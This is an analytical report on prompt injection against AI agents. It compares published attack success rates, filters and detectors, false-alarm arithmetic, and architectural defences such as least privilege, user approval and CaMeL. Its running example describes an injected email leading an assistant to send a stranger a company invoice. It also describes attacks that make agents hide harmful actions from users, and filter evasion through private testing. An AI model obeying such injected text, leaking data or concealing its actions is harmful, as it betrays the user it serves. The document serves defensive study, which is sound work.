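A follow-up competition covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for 13 models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are far lower than the 27.1% of 2025. Newer models may be part of the reason, but the definition of success had also changed. In most settings, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final answer.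 In one, the agent had to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The success rate depends just as much on the denominator. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of all attempts, the basis Dziemian and colleagues use, but 12.8% of submitted attempts.

### How developers and governments report the results

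Most AI developers publish test results in a system card or technical report when they release a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the US company Reflection, has separate subsections on prompt injection. One describes Gray Swan's arena for indirect injection, in which attackers try to cause irreversible actions such as deleting data, stealing private files or making payments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped set up the arena, which Gray Swan has run repeatedly since late 2025. The largest American developers therefore share a measure of injection that does not test whether a model produces forbidden text.

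OpenAI's 2025 system cards, as promptfoo's guide describes them, use measures that can't sensibly be averaged together. The GPT-5 card reports that over 99.5% of replies were not unsafe across harm categories. The card for Operator, a web-browsing agent, reports the precision of its injection monitors (the share of alarms that were real attacks) and their recall (the share of real attacks that set off an alarm).

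Governments also separate the two, but their headings are inconsistent. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI puts hijacking under "Agent Security" and harmful requests under "Safeguards". UK AISI lists *AgentDojo*, a test of hijacking, under safeguards in its public collection of tests. Someone comparing US and UK results for "safeguards" could therefore be comparing resistance to hijacking with refusal of harmful requests.

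### Whether a combined score helps buyers

A rough score might be better than none for a buyer who is choosing among a dozen models and may not have time to read all their system cards. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that comparative benchmarks can inform people about the risks of models they might adopt, which is a good argument for putting models on a common scale. But CAISI was writing about the follow-up competition, which measured only hijacking.

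Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows how a combined score can hide a weakness to prompt injection. Superagent, the vendor that complained about general-purpose content filters, carried out the study for Ubicloud, a cloud company. It rated four models from 0 to 100 on refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection, data protection and factual accuracy, weighting all five equally. It then had an AI agent invent new attacks and rated the models again. In this second round, Nemotron scored 50.2 overall and DeepSeek 35.3, so a buyer comparing overall scores would prefer Nemotron. But 11 of 12 prompt injection attacks worked on Nemotron and 5 of 12 on DeepSeek, which gave them prompt injection scores of 8.3 and 58.3. DeepSeek may well be the better choice for an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

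Twelve attacks are very few, and the attacking agent chose different ones for each model, so this isn't firm evidence that DeepSeek resists injection better. On the standard tests, which included AgentDojo, Nemotron had scored 99.4 for injection and DeepSeek 59.0. Superagent warns readers not to treat the second round as a precise ranking, but it published every component score, so a buyer can see that the injection results differ between rounds. The totals alone would have shown only that Nemotron did better in both.

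In *Security methods, safety goals*, Leal (2025) makes a more ambitious case for measuring the two together. Leal describes red teaming as a security method that should serve safety, and wants testers to measure how much harm they prevent, whether from fraud, leaked data or harmful content. The total harm prevented would be more useful than an average success rate, because it would account for how bad each failure is. But it depends on what the buyer stands to lose, which the tester usually doesn't know.

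Suppose the two email assistants that both scored 15% each face equal numbers of harmful requests and injections, a harmful answer costs the company C, and a successful injection costs it I. The average loss for one harmful request and one injection together is 0.20C for system A and 0.033C + 0.50I for system B, so A is the better choice whenever I is more than a third of C. A company whose assistant can send its customers' invoices to strangers would almost certainly choose A, while one that runs a storytelling app for children, with no tools and no private data, would probably choose B.

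## Can content filters and refusal training stop prompt injection?

Filters for harmful content and refusal training are the most familiar protections for a chatbot, but they stop an injection only when the injected request is itself something a content policy forbids. Two similar-looking defences target injection directly: a classifier that flags attempts to override instructions, and training that teaches a model to rank instructions by source.

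### What each defence responds to

Llama Guard and Prompt Guard are classifiers that run outside the model. Llama Guard flags harmful content, while Prompt Guard flags attempts to override earlier instructions.

Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline certain requests, whoever makes them. Source-ranking training makes it more likely to ignore instructions that arrive somewhere without authority, such as a tool result, even if they are harmless. OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy. SecAlign, an academic method from 2024, uses inputs with an instruction planted in their data, which need not be harmful. It trains the model to prefer a reply that does what the user asked over one that obeys the planted instruction.

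The table shows what each defence should do if it works as intended. In the third case, a web page contains an instruction for the assistant to fill its summary with racist abuse.

| Defence | Case A: threatening letter | Case B: stolen invoice | Abusive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content classifier | Blocks it | Lets it through | Blocks it |
| Override classifier | Lets it through | Lets it through if the email is polite | Depends on the wording |
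| Refusal training | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
| Source-ranking training | Complies | Ignores the stranger | Ignores the web page |

Refusal and source-ranking give opposite results in cases A and B, so a developer who wants both results has to train for both.

### Why the invoice gets through

The assistant in case B handles four texts in turn: the user's request to go through the new mail, the stranger's email, the tool call that sends the invoice, and the outgoing message. A harmful-content classifier that checked all four would give each a low score, because no content policy forbids any of them.

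As with Model Armor, lowering the threshold doesn't help, because an honest customer's email may have the same wording as the thief's and so get the same score. For emails with that wording, the filter's detection rate equals its false alarm rate, no matter how much data the classifier was trained on.

Refusal training fails for a related reason. Forwarding an invoice isn't a prohibited request, and an assistant that refused to forward invoices would be useless to an accounts department.

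These defences help when the injected request is visibly harmful. A refusal-trained model may decline to write the racist summary, and if it doesn't, an output filter may catch the abuse. In CAISI's ransom task, only the ransom demand looks like a crime, and a model that refuses at that point might already have sent away the user's files and deleted the originals. A model that reads all the instructions together might refuse at the start, so the attacker has a reason to leave the demand out of the injection and send it himself.

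Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, measured how well checks for harm also detect injection. They tested 33 filtering systems from 17 developers, including specialised classifiers and general-purpose models asked whether a text was harmful. The test for harmful requests used 1,400 prompts, 300 of them benign. The researchers paraphrased the machine-written examples because a small Mistral model had scored a suspicious 97% on prompts generated by another Mistral model. After the paraphrasing, it scored 94%.

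The best systems of both types caught between 93% and 96% of harmful requests and replies, most with very few false alarms. On two public sets of prompt injections, no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, including gpt-oss-120b, which had caught 93.5% of the harmful requests. Two dedicated detectors, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, caught 92.1% and 95.6% of the injections.

Waibl and colleagues asked the general-purpose models only about harm, and they note that asking about injection might have narrowed the gap. The comparison is therefore unfair as a ranking of models, but it is good evidence of what a check for harm misses. It probably overstates how well such a check detects injections, because some of them presumably also contained harmful requests. The researchers also didn't test agents, so the sets had no equivalent of an assistant that fetches a stranger's email and can act on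 it.

### Harmless sentences that look like attacks

Override classifiers can mistake harmless text for an attack because it contains words common in attacks. For example, "Please ignore my previous email, the meeting is on Tuesday" is an ordinary message that contains a phrase typical of injections. Researchers call these false alarms over-defence.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this called NotInject. It consists of 339 harmless sentences, so any alarm they set off is false. To build it, the researchers found words that were much more frequent in a set of injections than elsewhere, removed the irrelevant ones, and had language models write harmless sentences using the rest. A third of the sentences contain one trigger word, a third contain two and a third contain three.

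*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, on NotInject combined with 339 real attacks. With its threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts, LLM Guard caught none of the attacks. At 5%, it caught 0.3%, or about one attack. But on a larger set of ordinary injections, where the harmless prompts didn't imitate attacks, LLM Guard did better than the detectors Akinrele and Gowda had built themselves.

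The researchers' own detectors varied just as much. They trained these on 694 prompts and tested them on new prompts from the same collections and on three unfamiliar sets. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector based on the language model DeBERTa caught 94% of attacks from the familiar collections but 52% of those in the first unfamiliar set. On the NotInject set, a simple model that counted words and word pairs performed best overall. Commercial detectors have far more training data, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the best product works. They are better evidence that a detection rate from one set of texts doesn't predict the rate on another, including a company's own mail.

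The first unfamiliar set, which combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions, also shows how researchers merge injection and harmful content. Akinrele and Gowda counted a plain request for weapon instructions as something a "prompt injection" detector should catch, even though such a request doesn't override any instructions. A detector could do well on that set by recognising dangerous subjects and still miss every politely worded injection.

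Harmful-content classifiers raise fewer false alarms over trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two of them, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, raised none on NotInject. Granite's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% for sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% for those with three, while the rates for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard stayed below 4%. A low rate means fewer ordinary messages are blocked, but it doesn't show that LLaDA-Guard or ShieldGemma can stop an injection, because a classifier that ignored injections completely would also score zero.

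False alarms on jailbreaks are harder to interpret. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests inside typical jailbreak wording, such as a role-play, and labelled them benign. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of real jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. The median false alarm rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models, which responded more to what the user wanted. However, under Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2, an explicit attempt to override instructions is malicious even if the request itself is harmless, so some of these false alarms would count as correct. To know which figure matters, a buyer first has to decide whether the filter should catch harmful requests or attempts to override instructions.

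Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five lightweight defences, including input filters and a second check of the model's answer, on ten small open models. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long, reasoning-heavy prompts consistently got past them. The researchers collected 94 injection scenarios and 73 jailbreak scenarios, but counted an attack as successful only if the reply violated the model's safety policies, so a model that followed an injected instruction to send a stranger an invoice would have passed.

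All these tests used fixed collections of attacks. Akinrele and Gowda cite research that found many existing detectors ineffective against strong attackers or those who adapt to the defence.

### Injection rates in late 2026

Training has produced the clearest progress. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks worked about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77%, about 75 times as often. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for the next model. Direct attacks worked 0.01% of the time and indirect ones 2.87%.

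Case B is an indirect attack, so the higher figure applies. The difference fits Ye and colleagues' findings on role confusion, because a model that judges a text's source partly by its style will sometimes mistake a stranger's request for the user's. An open-ended request from the user makes the attack even harder to recognise, because it gives incoming emails some authority and the model has to judge how much.

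Attacks on Anthropic's models succeed less often on some tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against the July 2026 model Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Zero out of 129 is a very good result, but if 2% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still include no vulnerable ones about once in fourteen times. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

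These tests use different attacks, so their figures don't show whether OpenAI's models or Anthropic's are more resistant. An outside test with different attacks can also find weaknesses that a developer's test missed. The security company PromptArmor built its test around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but even one working attack shows that a model isn't immune.

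A model can also refuse malicious requests less often than another and still resist injection at least as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models tested. Yet it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, though Anthropic cautions that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Predicting the injection results from the refusal rate would have wrongly placed Opus 5.5 below Opus 5.

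The improvement hasn't been steady from one model to the next, and developers can summarise mixed results favourably. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection test. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both statements can be true, because on tests of coding and computer use, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 above one of its earlier models and below another.

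### A 95% filter against a stream and against an attacker

Suppose a filter catches 95% of forbidden texts, about the rate of the best systems in BELLS-O. If users ask an assistant for 1,000 threatening letters a year and don't reword their requests when blocked, the filter stops about 950 letters. About 50 still get through, but the filter has prevented most of the harm.

Now suppose an attacker wants one success and can make 50 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter. The chance that the filter stops them all is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the attacker gets through at least once with probability

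1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

If a filter catches 95% of injections, an attacker has an even chance of getting at least one through after 14 attempts. Over 50 attempts, the chance would be about 39% with a filter that caught 99%, and about 5% with one that caught 99.9%. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 with safeguards had stopped 89% of injections in one test. Simon Willison commented that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

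Neither calculation is safe without its assumptions. The first requires a fixed stream, and a user who rewords a blocked request has become an attacker of the filter. The second requires independent attempts, which real tests contradict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for strong attacks on that model:

| Attempts | Observed success | Predicted if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
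|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

As in CAISI's tests, the formula greatly overestimates the success rate after many attempts because some attacks hardly ever work. A simple alternative assumes that 37% of attacks never work and the other 63% all have the same chance of success on each attempt. To match the first row, that chance must be 4.7% / 63%, or about 7.5%. The predicted success rate is then 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10), or about 34%, after ten attempts and 63% after 100. This fits the observations very well, although many other mixtures would also fit three numbers.

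More generally, if p varies from one attack to another, the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k is always lower than the formula's value at the average p when k is greater than one. The simple formula therefore overstates the danger from repeating the same few attacks. It can understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure and improves later attempts.

An attacker may be able to make his attempts in private, because anyone can download Prompt Guard and test emails against it until one passes. If the victim uses the same filter, that email will get past it on the first try. The attacker still has to make the model obey, but the filter's 95% figure no longer measures his chance of being blocked.

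### One real alarm in a thousand

False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose a company's assistant reads a million messages, ten of which contain injections, and the detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. It raises about 9.5 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.00095

About one in a thousand flagged messages is an attack. If the company blocks every flagged message, it loses 10,000 legitimate emails to stop nine or ten attacks. If a person spends a minute checking each flagged message, the work takes 167 hours, or about a month full-time. This is why Akinrele and Gowda measured detection at low false alarm rates, where some otherwise good detectors missed most attacks.

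The result depends mainly on how rare attacks are. If 10,000 of the million messages contained injections, about half the alarms would be real. If only ten did, the detector could flag only about one ordinary message in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. PIGuard's false alarm rate of 0.3% in BELLS-O is very good, but with ten injections it would still produce about 330 false alarms for each real one.

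The calculation also assumes that the false alarm rate from a test applies to the company's own mail. A security firm whose staff often discuss prompt injection would probably have a much higher rate, while a florist might have a lower one. A company can measure its own false alarm rate by running the detector without blocking anything, but it can't measure the detection rate this way, because it doesn't know which of the messages the detector didn't flag were attacks.

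### Average cases and worst cases

Qi and colleagues explain the difference between the two calculations as one between average-case and worst-case reasoning. Accidental failures stay fairly stable once developers have identified them, so a large enough sample can show how often each type occurs. The developer can then look for settings θ, of a filter or a model, that make the expected loss as small as possible:

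min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], where x is drawn from D

Here L(θ, x) is the harm that follows from text x under those settings, and D is the distribution of texts that users normally send. Refusal training works this way, with a collection of prohibited requests standing in for D. An attacker doesn't draw from D. He chooses x from the set S of everything he could write, so the developer has to minimise the largest loss he could cause:

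min over θ of max over x in S of L(θ, x)

Security and harmlessness can favour different filters. Suppose one filter catches 95% of every kind of harmful text. Another catches 99% of every kind except one, which it always misses and which makes up 1% of all harmful text. The second filter is better on average, because it lets through about 2% of harmful text and the first lets through 5%. But an attacker who discovers the exception gets past the second filter every time. Qi and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker who controls the cause of a failure can trigger it at will, even if it might happen by accident only once in a million times.

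In BELLS-O, many of the systems caught most jailbreaks overall, but 17 of the 19 tested on jailbreaks caught fewer than half of those that drew the request in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). The median detection rate for these jailbreaks was 11.6%. Ordinary users almost never write this way, so the weakness hardly affects a filter's average performance on their messages, but an attacker can use ASCII art every time.

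In security research, a single successful attack often discredits a defence, but this worst-case standard can be too severe. Qi and colleagues object to dismissing refusal training and filters altogether on this basis, because both reduce accidental harm even though a determined attacker can defeat them. For example, a filter that stops 95% of violent passages is useful in a children's storytelling app, even if a skilled attacker could bypass it. Qi and colleagues recommend evaluating such measures separately with and without an attacker. The app's developer would then have grounds to keep the filter, and the developer of an email assistant would know not to rely on it.

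### Do filters raise the attacker's cost?

Supporters of filters can reply that an imperfect filter is still worth having if it makes attacks harder. There is good evidence that the right safeguards do this. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about three on average to succeed without safeguards and 200 with them.

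Other safeguards have achieved much less. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while the improved version reduced it to 1.4%. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These figures cover each set of safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much of the effect came from classifiers.

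Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If a filter catches 95% of attacks and attempts are independent, he triggers 19 alarms on average before his first success. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an honest sender would need to write about 1,900 messages to trigger as many. A company that counts alarms by sender could therefore spot him even though most individual alarms are false. This would be much harder if he used a new address for every email or had already tested his text out of the company's sight.

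Raising the cost of a successful attack provides less protection when each attempt is cheap, and emails are almost free. An attacker who emails one injection to a mailbox at each of 10,000 companies and succeeds 0.5% of the time gets into 50 of them, and he may not care which. He has fewer chances against one particular company, so the same safeguards protect it better from a targeted attack that needs many attempts than they protect all 10,000 from a mass mailing.

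The reply also depends on the filter responding to the attack. A harmful-content filter does not make case B any harder for the attacker, because the polite email passes on the first attempt, and an override classifier helps little if the request contains no override. Source-ranking training does make the attack harder, since it also applies to polite requests. But a success rate of 2% or 3% per attempt is still high for an assistant that can send out a company's invoices, even if it would be acceptable for one that only summarises newsletters.

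## Which defences limit the damage from an injection, and what do they leave open?

Filters and training make an injection less likely to work. Other defences limit what a successful injection can do, mostly through permissions and ordinary code outside the model. A developer can draw up a threat model to find out which of these an application needs.

### A threat model for the email assistant

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give a threat model for an assistant that manages its user's email and calendar. The attackers are outsiders who can send the user emails and invitations containing text, images and attachments. They may want to steal information, send messages in his name, or delete or hide messages he needs to see. The threat model excludes the user as an attacker because the assistant has the same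 access as he does, so he has nothing to gain by tricking it.

The developer next lists the entry points, which are all the places where an outsider's text can reach the model, including some that look trustworthy. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled, uploaded files, automatically saved memories and text quoted inside the user's own message have no more authority than a web page. A paragraph that the user pastes from a stranger's email therefore needs the same treatment as the email.

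The first trust boundary lies between these sources and the model's input. Because the model mixes everything it reads, there is a second boundary between the model and its tools, where the application should treat each tool call as if the stranger might have written it. A third lies between the model's reply and the software that displays it. Comparing the attackers' goals with the assistant's permissions then shows which controls it needs:

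| What the attacker wants | What makes it possible | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice | The assistant can send any file to any address | Block unfamiliar recipients or ask the user first |
| The text of a private conversation | The user's software loads images from any server | Load images only from approved servers |
| A message to a colleague in the user's name | The assistant can send internal mail unsupervised | Ask the user about internal mail too |
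| To hide a warning from the user | The assistant can delete and move messages | Withhold both permissions |
| A password | The developer put it in the system prompt | Keep passwords out of the model's input |
| To run up the company's bill | The assistant can take any number of steps | Limit steps and spending |

The advice on passwords also appears in OWASP's 2026 list. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the system prompt.

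This threat model doesn't cover the threatening letter in case A, because the user isn't an attacker and the letter's recipient isn't one of the mailbox owner's assets. A developer who wants to prevent such letters has to start from a content policy.

### Planning for a model that will be fooled

In his post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because they don't distinguish instructions from data, and detectors, special training and markers only try to add that distinction. He therefore doubts that developers will ever fully mitigate injection, and warns against products that claim to "stop" it. He says an LLM may be unsuitable for a job if the organisation can't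 tolerate the remaining risk.

Even if this argument is right, attacks need not succeed often, and their success rates have fallen considerably in the newest models. The argument is about models that read a single stream, so a different architecture might weaken it. But no developer can yet rule out a successful injection. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement among researchers that injection can be contained but not solved.

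OWASP gives similar advice in its 2026 list. Mend.io reports that the project's leaders tell developers to stop trying to build a model that can't be fooled and instead make sure that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson recommends "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

A simple formula shows the difference between the two approaches. If an application faces n attacks, each with probability p of success, and each success costs L, the expected loss is

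n × p × L

Filters and training reduce p, while restrictions on the assistant reduce L. Planning for a fooled model means setting p to 1 and checking whether L is tolerable. David C suggests judging this by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. That might be a bad summary if the assistant only summarises public newsletters, but it could be the loss of every file in the mailbox for the assistant in case B.

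### The lethal trifecta

To prevent theft, Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The assistant in Case B has all three: it can access the invoice, it reads the stranger's email, and it can send mail. Removing any one would stop the theft.

- **Private data:** the developer could restrict the assistant to a mailbox for general enquiries that contains no invoices. The model might still obey the stranger, but it would have no invoice to send.
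- **Untrusted content:** the application could show the model only messages from approved senders, so that the stranger's email never reached it. This is weaker than it sounds, because an approved customer might forward a stranger's text or lose control of their account.
- **A way out:** the assistant could summarise mail but not send it, and the user's software could refuse to load images from outside. The model might then try to send the invoice, but the attempt would fail.

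Each change makes the assistant less useful. Many people want an email assistant because it can read strangers' messages and use private files to answer them. Willison notes that any tool that reads email is a source of untrusted content, since anyone can write to the mailbox. Users can also create the dangerous combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages them to combine tools from different suppliers, and no supplier can see the whole set.

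The trifecta rule covers only data theft. A stranger who wants the assistant to delete a security warning needs it to read an email he sent and to have permission to delete messages, but not to send data out. Developers who check only for the trifecta would miss this attack, which is in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' threat model.

### Permissions and automatic requests

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read messages but not to delete them. Mend.io also recommends credentials that expire quickly and human approval for anything irreversible, and points out that application security has used such controls for twenty years. Before applying them, a company has to know which AI components it has and what they can reach. Mend.io, which sells a product for identifying this, says very few large companies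 know.

David C describes a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The stranger in case B has no right to fetch invoices, so the assistant could not fetch one while handling his email, whatever the email said. But it also couldn't answer an honest customer who had lost an invoice, unless the user stepped in.

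Developers can easily overlook requests that software makes automatically. Willison's *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* discusses link previews as well as images. Chat programs such as Slack fetch any web address that appears in a message to show the page's title and a picture. If an injection makes the assistant post a link to the attacker's server with private data in the address, fetching the preview sends that data to the attacker before anyone clicks. A developer can switch off previews for the assistant's messages and load images only from approved servers.

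These restrictions remove little that users want, and Willison says vendors have fixed most reported leaks by blocking the route by which data could leave. But the restrictions don't stop users from clicking a link themselves. In a 2024 demonstration against Slack's assistant, the link carrying the stolen data was labelled "click here to reauthenticate".

### Asking the user first

The application can ask the user to approve a message before the assistant sends it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is a fairly small burden on a desktop computer, because the user has just asked for the action and is willing to look at it. Reviewing an email through a voice interface is much harder. They also warn against skipping approval for internal mail, because an attacker may want to send a colleague a request that appears to come from the user. Even a careful reader can miss stolen data hidden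 in characters the screen doesn't display.

Most people aren't careful all day. Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how people who are constantly asked to approve actions start saying yes to everything. He adds that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times on each of 250 working days, and ten of those 10,000 requests come from attacks. A user who approves everything without reading is right 99.9% of the time, so he has little reason to start reading. If the assistant asks only about unfamiliar recipients, it might ask twice a day. If all ten attacks involve such recipients, one request in 50 is malicious, and the user has more reason to pay attention. But messages to colleagues then go unchecked, which is the exception that Beurer-Kellner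 et al. warn against. The developer has to weigh the risk of unchecked messages against the risk that users approve requests without reading them.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A more ambitious defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. In 2023 Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this design.

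When the user asks the assistant to go through his new mail, CaMeL's privileged model sees only that request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
mail = get_new_mail()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", mail)
show_user(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The stranger's email reaches the quarantined model, which may well follow the instructions in it. But the quarantined model's answer only fills the variable `summary`, and the privileged model never reads it. No line of the program sends mail, and the stranger can't add one, so the theft in case B fails.

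The plan alone isn't always enough. Suppose the user says, "Send Anna the invoice she asked for this morning." The quarantined model has to find Anna's address in the mail, and a stranger who claims to be Anna might get it to return his own address. The program would then follow the correct plan but send the invoice to the stranger. The CaMeL paper pointed out this flaw in Willison's original design, and he acknowledged it.

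Their solution is to have the interpreter attach tags, called capabilities, to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. An address extracted from an untrusted email is untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for the invoice could be

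allow send(file, recipient) only if recipient ∈ Readers(file)

Here Readers(file) is the set of people allowed to read the file. The stranger isn't in it, so the interpreter refuses to send the invoice or asks the user. Unlike a text filter, the policy uses information about who is allowed to read the file.

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must write and maintain its security policies, and that frequent requests for approval will tire them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies difficult himself.

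### What CaMeL achieved and cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests support the security claim but show a much greater loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their set-up and had an interest in the comparison, so their result needs confirmation from other tests.

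In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran several defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, with 13,935 attacks per defence. They also built a defence, CapLite, so they too had an interest in the results. In each of the other defences in the table, the agent's own model writes something that ordinary code then enforces.

| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per run |
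|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy for allowing tool calls | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, which fixed rules check | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL cut successful attacks by more than 99%, but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agents, mainly because small models often wrote programs that didn't run. Granite-4.2-8B did so in 68% of its runs. CaMeL then requests up to ten repairs, which uses more tokens. A program that doesn't run fails the task but leaves the data safe, whereas an attack gets through when a model mistakenly writes a policy that allows too much, as happened with Progent.

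With a suitable model, CaMeL can reduce task completion much less. On Gemma-4-12B, with attacks present, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks, compared with 63.4% for the undefended agent. CaMeL stopped every attack, while 357 of 929 succeeded against the undefended agent. But Xu and colleagues found no significant trend towards fewer broken programs as models became more capable overall, so a developer would have to test the particular model.

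CaMeL can also be slow. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL took an average of 81.7 seconds per task on 200 AgentDojo cases, against 6.3 seconds with no defence and 10.3 with the paper's own system. A wait of over a minute may be acceptable for preparing a payment overnight, but probably not for answering a question about this morning's mail. CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, it needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent for the median task.

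### Simpler designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, and CaMeL is an example of the most flexible one. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's models can meet this standard, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

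| Pattern | How it works | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Little, but the assistant can't summarise mail |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Injected text can change what a planned email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A document can get itself put in the wrong category |
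| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | The quarantined model can return a false address |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Injected text can still change a message's contents |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Text in the retrieved data can still influence the reply |

Map-reduce suits a task such as finding this month's invoices and sending them to the accounts department. A model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it contains an invoice. An injection in a malicious file can cause a false yes, so that the file is sent with the invoices, but it can't change where they are sent. The attacker could have achieved the same result by sending a fake invoice.

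CapLite is a stricter form of plan-then-execute. Before the model reads any untrusted data, it commits to every action that changes something. Fixed rules then check each recipient, amount and web address against the user's request, and reject any that the user didn't state. If the user asks the assistant to go through his mail, the plan doesn't include sending anything, so case B fails. If he asks it to pay the amount in an email, CapLite has to ask him to confirm the figure.

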